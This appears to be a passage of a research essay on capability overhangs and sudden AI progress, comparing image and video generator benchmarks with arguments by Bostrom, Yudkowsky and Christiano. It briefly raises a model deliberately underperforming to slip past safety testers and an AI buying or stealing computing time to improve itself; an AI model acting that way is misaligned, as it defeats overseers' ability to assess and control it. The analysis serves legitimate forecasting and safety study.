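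On GenOlympiad, Nano Banana Pro appears to be a very large jump. The best score had risen by 0.3 points in the five months before August 2025, or 0.72 points a year. Extending that trend gives 5.7 for November, and Nano Banana Pro scored 18.2 points more. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 25 years, well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

But the number of years is almost meaningless. With at most 801 prompts, chance could easily change the 0.3-point gain by 2.2 points in either direction. If the true gain was 2.5 points, the yearly rate was 6 points and the jump was worth 2.8 years. If it was zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. The 18-point improvement itself was real, because it is far more than chance would produce. The choice of prompts also inflates the number of years, since a test made of things that models in 2026 find hard will leave most earlier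 models near zero.

LM Arena's voters saw a much smaller difference between Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, preferring the Pro version about 61% of the time. The big jump in their ranking came five months later, with GPT-Image-2. From August 2025 to February 2026, the top rating rose 125 points, or 250 a year, and at that pace it would have reached about 1322 in April. GPT-Image-2's rating of 1520 was 198 points higher, equal to 0.8 years of progress at the earlier pace. The jump is 0.6 years if the pace is calculated only from August to December 2025, and 1.2 years if it is calculated only from November to February.

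A similar ranking puts GPT-Image-2 much closer to its rivals. An early copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists it at 1339, with GPT-Image-1.5 second at 1265. That 74-point lead corresponds to winning 60% of the votes. In a later copy, GPT-Image-2 has fallen to 1171. The model presumably didn't get worse, since Elo ratings are relative and can shift when new rivals arrive or the site changes its scale. Ratings copied on different dates therefore do not form a reliable series. The LM Arena figures have the same weakness, though probably to a lesser degree. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* lists GPT-Image-1.5 at 1248 in February 2026, 16 points below the WaveSpeed figure.

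The two kinds of measure show the jump at different releases. GenOlympiad tests counting and calculation, while voters may care more about whether a picture looks good. I would take a claim of a general leap in image generation more seriously if both measures had risen sharply at the same release, but that didn't happen with Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-2.

Prompting had a large effect on GenOlympiad scores too. When OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. This 18-point gain is larger than the 10 points OpenAI's image models had gained in the previous 18 months. Much of the gain came from prompts that require a calculation, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The language model could work out numbers for the dice, so the image model only had to draw them. This is an elicitation gap for the image model, but part of the ability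 came from the language model.

### Video generation, 2023 to 2026

The record for video has many more gaps. The maze test compared Veo 2 with Veo 3, and the August 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues covers later systems. Data on clip length are available for the whole period, but clip length is a poor measure of quality.

| System | First shown | Longest single clip | Mazes solved within ten attempts | He and colleagues' score |
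|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-2 | March 2023 | 4 seconds | – | – |
| Sora | February 2024 | 60 seconds shown, 20 released | – | – |
| Veo 2 | December 2024 | 8 seconds | 14% | – |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds | 78% | – |
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | 5 seconds | – | 22 |
| Veo 3.1 | October 2025 | 8 seconds | – | 32 |
| Seedance 2.0 | February 2026 | 15 seconds | – | 51 |

Sora was a very large jump in clip length, and every later system in the table produced shorter clips. This fits Grace's finding that measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend that equaled ten or more years of earlier progress, while other measures had 0.7.

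In He and colleagues' results, the score rose 10 points in the three months between Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1, a rate of 40 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 45 by February 2026. Seedance 2.0 scored 51, which put it roughly two months ahead of the trend.

This comparison is weak because Wan 2.2, though a leading open model, may not have been the best video generator in July 2025. If the best system then would have scored 28, the rate was only 16 points a year and Seedance 2.0 was about ten months ahead. These figures don't suggest a jump of several years, but they cover only seven months and leave out the period in which Sora appeared.

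### Ceilings, dates and missing points

A score with a maximum also limits the jump it can record. If a score out of 100 rises 8 points a year, it can't record a jump of more than 12.5 years, and the limit is lower when the trend is already partway up the scale. GenEval's scores rose so fast that even a perfect image generator would have scored less than a year ahead of the trend at any release in the table above. The smooth GenEval record is good evidence that none of these models was six months ahead by mid-2025, but it can't rule out a ten-year jump, because the scale could not record one.

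A different scale can show whether a test's ceiling is hiding a jump. AI Impacts checked AlexNet using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no ten-year jump on any of them. For Nano Banana, replacing the GenEval score with the logarithm of the odds of success removes the ceiling and raises the jump from two weeks of earlier progress to about five months. The jump is larger on this scale because the share of failed pictures fell by almost half, from 12.3% to 6.9%. Tests with very low scores, such as GenOlympiad, can instead exaggerate a jump, because almost any improvement looks like decades of progress when the earlier trend is nearly flat.

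The measured size of a jump also depends on the date chosen for it. In the three-year bet on composition, the best generators had passed none of the five prompts in June 2022, two in January 2024 and, by Alexander's count, three in December 2024. GPT-4o then passed all five. It was 17 months ahead of the trend if dated to its release in March 2025, or about 25 months ahead if dated to OpenAI's first demonstration ten months earlier, assuming the demonstrated version could already pass all five.

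A delay makes a jump look larger to the people waiting for the product. ChatGPT users had DALL-E 3 from October 2023 until March 2025. If the new generator was exactly on a trend of 8 points a year, they would have seen an 11-point improvement overnight, though it would not count as a jump under AI Impacts' method.

Finally, two results are too few to establish a trend. Veo 3 solved 64 percentage points more of the mazes than Veo 2 after only five months, but there is no earlier score to show how much improvement was normal. Google showed the first Veo in May 2024. If that model would have solved none of the mazes, Veo 3's jump was worth 2.3 years. If it would have solved 10%, progress before Veo 3 had been much slower and the jump was worth 8.9 years. The rate of improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 can't be used to predict the next model's score either, because another five months at that rate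 would bring it to 142%.

### The six cases compared

In the table, "training" means that a model's abilities changed, "testing" means that the scoring or the choice of test made the change look sharper, and "access" means that more people could use the ability.

| Case | Gap | What closed it | How long it took | Where the jump was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue circles | Elicitation | Stronger prompts or a change to the model's internal state; in some runs, more training | About 2,000 training steps before the normal prompt worked, if it ever did | Training |
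| Spelling and composition | Mostly none, though Google held back Imagen | Letter-aware encoders and better models | Three years for the five-prompt bet | Mostly testing; training for spelling |
| Stable Diffusion | Release, then elicitation | Published weights, then cheap fine-tuning | Four months after DALL-E 2's announcement, then six months for the main additions | Access |
| Voice Engine and GPT-4o | Release | A rival for voice cloning; OpenAI's own launch for images | Weeks for voice cloning in general; ten months for GPT-4o | Access, with some further training of GPT-4o |
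| Veo 3 | Elicitation | Researchers trying many tasks and wordings | About four months from Veo 3's launch in May 2025 to the study | Training for mazes; testing for much of the reasoning |
| Sexual deepfakes | Rule | National laws and the EU ban, with enforcement still incomplete | 1.6 to 9 years, depending on the rule | Access |

Each elicitation gap had something different missing. The circle models did not yet respond properly to the normal prompt, whereas Veo 3's customers only needed the right wording. Stable Diffusion's users had to supply new material, such as photographs of their own dog.

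Who controlled the release gaps also differed. OpenAI decided when ChatGPT users got GPT-4o's image generator, and ElevenLabs decided when the public got voice cloning. Stability AI closed one gap by publishing its weights, which also let thousands of people start looking for ways to close another.

The deepfake case is the only one in which wider access opened the gap, and that gap was by far the slowest to close. The other gaps that closed did so within months, once a company released a model or someone tried the right prompt.

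## What the cases say about sudden progress in AI

The six cases bear on a broader argument, that AI as a whole could improve suddenly because people have left a large reserve of ability or hardware unused. The argument has four steps:

1. Existing AI systems, or existing computers, could do far more than anyone currently gets from them.
2. A cheap change, such as a better algorithm or a new way of prompting, releases this potential.
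3. The release improves many tasks at once, because the systems are general.
4. Progress therefore jumps well above its earlier trend.

The media cases support the first two steps of the argument but give little support to the third. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because an overhang confined to one task, such as drawing the lettering on signs, can't cause sudden progress in AI as a whole.

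### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked how long it would take to get from an AI about as capable as a person to one far beyond any person. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

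Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, the system improves four times as fast.

Overhangs are among Bostrom's reasons for thinking that recalcitrance might be low. A project with a working AI could scale it up by several orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. An AI that understood text as well as a person but read much faster could go through the whole internet and quickly learn a great deal. Meanwhile, success would attract investment, and eventually the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom concluded that the transition would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), a short article, makes a similar case and adds the hardware overhang, in which copies of the first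 such AI would soon outnumber humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains why existing hardware could matter so much. It borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, for the size of each round of an AI's improvement relative to the round reinvested to produce it. If k stays constant, the nth round after the first is kⁿ times the size of the first, so the rounds shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1.

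The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,155 rounds. Each doubling took two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerge late and lengthen the average round. A reactor with the same k that did not rely on those late neutrons would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's reactor example separates the return on each round from the time a round takes, though he doesn't claim that an AI would behave like a reactor. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories might need years for each round, while one that could buy or steal time on existing machines might need only days. By the time the spare machines ran out, the second AI might be capable enough to find gains elsewhere, so the overhang would only have to get the process started. Yudkowsky also thinks a large addition of hardware could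 push k from below 1 to above 1, although he sees no good way to estimate how likely that is.

### The case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build it first. On his view, slightly less capable AIs will already have transformed the economy by the time anyone has an extremely capable one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano was partly reviving arguments that economist Robin Hanson had made a decade earlier.

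AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review first published in 2018, applies similar reasoning to the idea of copying an AI onto every available computer. Software has always been easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but most of them already have one that is nearly as good, so music playback doesn't suddenly improve. According to the review, copying could amplify a jump that had some other cause, but it is unclear how copying could produce one. The review concludes that none of the arguments for a large jump are convincing, but that the question is still open.

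The review also considers whether intelligence might depend on one simple insight that nobody has had yet. If so, finding it could put a great deal of unused computing power to use at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps.

An economic objection is that nobody would leave such a valuable reserve unused. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any promising AI would probably already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could get. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* makes the same point about reading, asking why an AI would reach human level without first having read most of the internet. This has been true of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a large amount of text from the web, and it still got a fifth of three-digit additions wrong.

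Even a neglected reserve can be spent only once. Yudkowsky's k helps show how much this matters. If an overhang gives an initial gain of size g, and later rounds follow with k below 1, the total is

g + gk + gk² + … = g ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total gain is twice the initial gain, and if k is 0.9, it is ten times the initial gain. In both cases, the growth ends. A single release can lead to lasting acceleration only if k reaches 1, and we can't tell from the existence of an overhang whether it will.

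Yudkowsky answers a related objection, that the leap from chimpanzees to humans depended on thresholds, such as language, that a species crosses only once. He says every gain is like this in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. A long series of one-time gains is still a trend, and he sees no reason to expect it to stop at the human level. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all the large gains are behind us, but separate gains found at different times could also produce the gradual progress that Christiano expects.

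### Testing the steps on media models

Of the media cases, Stable Diffusion comes closest to a hardware overhang. Many people already owned a graphics card that could run it, so its release abruptly increased the number of people who could generate pictures without a company's permission. It did not raise the quality of the best pictures, because laboratories could already make pictures as good. The audio player in the AI Impacts review is a good comparison.

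Unused ability was common too, and releasing it often took little effort or money. Veo 3 needed only a differently worded prompt to produce mirror images, and fine-tuning a model with DreamBooth to depict a particular dog cost about 33 cents. These cases count against the strong claim that developers never leave easy gains unused. Google, for example, used a text encoder in Imagen that could not read individual letters, although its own researchers had already built one that could.

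However, researchers usually found these gains within months. They published the letter-aware image generators in the same year as Imagen, and they tested Veo 3's unadvertised skills about four months after its launch. Bostrom's scenario needs a reserve built up over a much longer period, or one that nobody can use until a missing piece is available.

The cases support the third step least. Letter-aware encoders greatly improved spelling, but generators that used only these encoders became worse at following the rest of the prompt. Fine-tuning the video model Wan 2.2 on reasoning examples helped far more on tasks that resembled the training than on other tasks. GPT-4o's image generator improved at lettering, editing and composition together, but it was a new model with a good deal of new training, so it isn't an example of unlocking an old model's hidden potential.

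Most of the jumps with a usable earlier trend equalled between a few weeks and about two years of progress at the earlier rate. On one test, better prompting produced a gain equal to about 14 months of progress, so releasing an overhang can matter as much as a new model, but this gain was limited to following short prompts.

The objection that a reserve can be spent only once also needs some qualification, because each new model can bring a new one. Better prompts brought large gains for FLUX.1-dev, from 2024, and again for GPT-Image-2.5, from 2026. What this does to the pace of progress depends on how the gap changes:

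change in what people get = change in what models can do − change in the gap

If the gap between what a model can do and what people get it to do is equally large in every generation, users see the same steady progress as they would without any overhang. They see a jump when someone suddenly closes a gap that has stayed open or widened for several generations. Predicting a jump therefore requires evidence that a model has hidden abilities, as well as knowing how long the gap has been open and whether one method could close most of it.

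### Why pictures may be a poor guide

Human perception limits how realistic synthetic media can seem. In one of the voice-cloning experiments, listeners called the clones human almost as often as the real voices. Even a much more accurate cloning system could hardly improve on that result. Software engineering and mathematics have no comparable limit. Yudkowsky finds it implausible that human-level thinking is a limit, partly because some people can't learn linear algebra while others can. Progress in realism could therefore level off while progress in research speeds up.

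The ceiling applies only to looking or sounding real, though. Image models still have much room to improve on prompts that require calculation, such as the one with 23 dice.

The other large difference is that better pictures do little to speed up AI research. Bostrom's argument depends on a point he calls crossover, after which most of an AI's improvement comes from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary product is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. An image generator probably contributes even less to building its successor. A language model that writes and tests code can contribute much more, so a jump in its abilities could make the next jump come sooner.

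But more effort doesn't always mean faster progress. The same guide describes renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 and then fell, while several measures of the technology improved at a surprisingly steady rate. Its author checked only this example, but it is a reason to ask how much each additional unit of AI research would achieve.

Video models may be more useful outside media than image generators are. *DreamGen* (Joel Jang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a video model on footage of a robot and used it to generate clips of the robot doing new things. Another model inferred the movements in each clip, and the researchers trained the robot's controller on the results. A humanoid robot performed 22 new behaviours, although people had only shown it how to pick things up and put them down. If this works widely, a sudden improvement in video generation could cause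 one in robotics. The method could also pass on the video model's mistakes, such as a tool that moves through the glass of an aquarium.

A video model that could reason about any scene would be an even more direct counterexample. Wiedemer and colleagues hoped Veo 3 might lead to one, but the stricter tests that followed don't yet support much confidence that it will.

### How much remains hidden in current models

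The evidence from media would matter less if language models had a large overhang, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning. In its most common form, a developer gives the model many problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This can turn a rare success into a regular one. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶), so the ability is already there, though few users would find it.

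In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better when each model had only one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. In these experiments, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made existing abilities more reliable. The study used fairly small, publicly available models, so the result may not hold for the much larger training runs behind the leading systems of 2026.

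If the result holds more widely, the reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024 are a better example of a broad overhang than any of the media cases, because similar training improved their mathematics, programming and science together. The result also suggests that developers have since used up much of that overhang.

People who think current models have little hidden capability add that the models often fail because they misunderstand a problem, and a better prompt or set of tools does little to fix that. Methods that do help often work for only one task and take human effort to design. Users can also apply far more computing power to each answer. One rough guess from 2025 was that this might equal six to 12 months of progress but would cost too much to be practical for most purposes.

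The opposing view is that models may still have hidden abilities. People found many of GPT-3's uses only after its release, and developers have since put more effort into building new models than into exploring old ones. Nobody can name a hidden ability today, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, so models may have more unused ability at tasks that are harder to check, such as running a business or operating unfamiliar software. A company could therefore judge a model safe because testers couldn't get it to do something dangerous, and somebody could later find a method that works. A sufficiently advanced model might also perform below its ability on purpose without testers noticing.

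Applying every method now known to the best model from a year or more ago, and seeing how close it gets to the newest one, could help narrow the disagreement. The GenEval results come close to this test for image models. FLUX.1-dev scored slightly higher with detailed prompts than Nano Banana, released a year later, did with the standard ones. However, GenEval's tasks are easy, and the comparison would be fairer if both models had used the detailed prompts. A similar result on difficult programming or research tasks would be much stronger evidence of a large overhang.

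### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A test from September 2026 shows how large the gap can be in a leading model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which favours no company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management. Context management determines which parts of a long record the model can still use when it chooses its next move.

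A difference of 37 points on the same day supports the view that ordinary test conditions can miss a great deal of a model's ability. But OpenAI designed the features that brought out this ability and may have trained Astra to use them, so the difference doesn't show that nobody knew about it. If OpenAI did train Astra this way, the standard harness removed something the model normally relies on. The standard score is still the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which is how ARC Prize uses it. The higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do, and an outside tester with only a generic harness would have badly underestimated it.

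The choice of score also affects how sudden the progress looks. ARC Prize reported that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July. A trend based on two results is weak, but it would put the best score at about 40% in early September. Astra's standard score was three or four months ahead of this trend. Its higher score would put it eight to ten months ahead, but part of that difference comes from changing the harness.

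By September, models had largely solved a test that every leading model had failed in March, but most of the rise in the standard score was on trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post, warns against confusing discontinuous progress with progress that is fast but continuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's forecast of fast but continuous progress. In his model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes far more capable than people within another year. Even if no single step were a jump, governments would have very little time to respond.

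### Do pauses and delays store up larger jumps?

If unused potential can produce jumps, slowing AI development might make them larger. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, another forum post, claims that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang of computing power. During the moratorium, chips would keep getting better and more numerous, and developers could use all of them when it ended.

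A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* distinguishes the room to scale up training before anyone builds human-level AI from the room such an AI would have to improve its own algorithms. A moratorium enlarges the first, which isn't quite the overhang Bostrom had in mind. But *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide from the same reading group, lists dangers Bostrom saw in abundant hardware generally, and these apply here too. People would have less time to respond during the transition, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Small projects would also have a better chance of competing, and they might take less care.

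OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for releasing increasingly powerful systems gradually, to give people, governments and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt. It also said that many at the company thought it safest for advanced AI to arrive soon but develop slowly from there, partly because an earlier arrival would leave a smaller compute overhang.

Suppose the largest training run normally quadruples in size each year. After a two-year pause, a developer could immediately attempt a run 16 times as large as the last one, which is the size someone would have reached by then without the pause. The eventual system is therefore no more capable than it would have been, but people lose the chance to learn from the intermediate systems in exchange for two years without them. *Short timelines* argues that this is a bad trade because time during the transition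 is worth more than time before it. That is plausible if the intermediate systems reveal problems that nobody could have studied earlier, and much less so if researchers already know what they need to work on.

The size of the jump also depends on how the pause works. The factor of 16 assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate, but they would have less reason to do so if they couldn't train better models. A government could also restrict chip production, or require developers to scale up in small steps after the pause. Progress in algorithms would be harder to control, because researchers could keep testing ideas on small models, so some overhang would probably remain.

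A drawback of gradual deployment is that it can bring more powerful systems closer, because each successful release brings in money for chips and encourages competitors. OpenAI profits from frequent releases, and its demand for data centres adds to the world's stock of hardware, so its argument for gradual deployment suits its interests. The argument may still be right, but the company's confidence in it shouldn't count for much.

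The media cases are a more direct test of the claim about delayed releases than of the claim about pauses in training. Delay made the visible jump larger for GPT-4o's image generator, but not for Voice Engine, which already had a rival product on sale. Releasing one or two intermediate versions of the image generator would have spread the change out.

The cases give less support to the claim that gradual release helps institutions adapt. Software for making sexual deepfakes improved in public for years while most lawmakers did little. But the Grok scandal caused conspicuous harm within a few weeks, and the EU began applying its ban less than a year later, though other pressures may have contributed to its decision.
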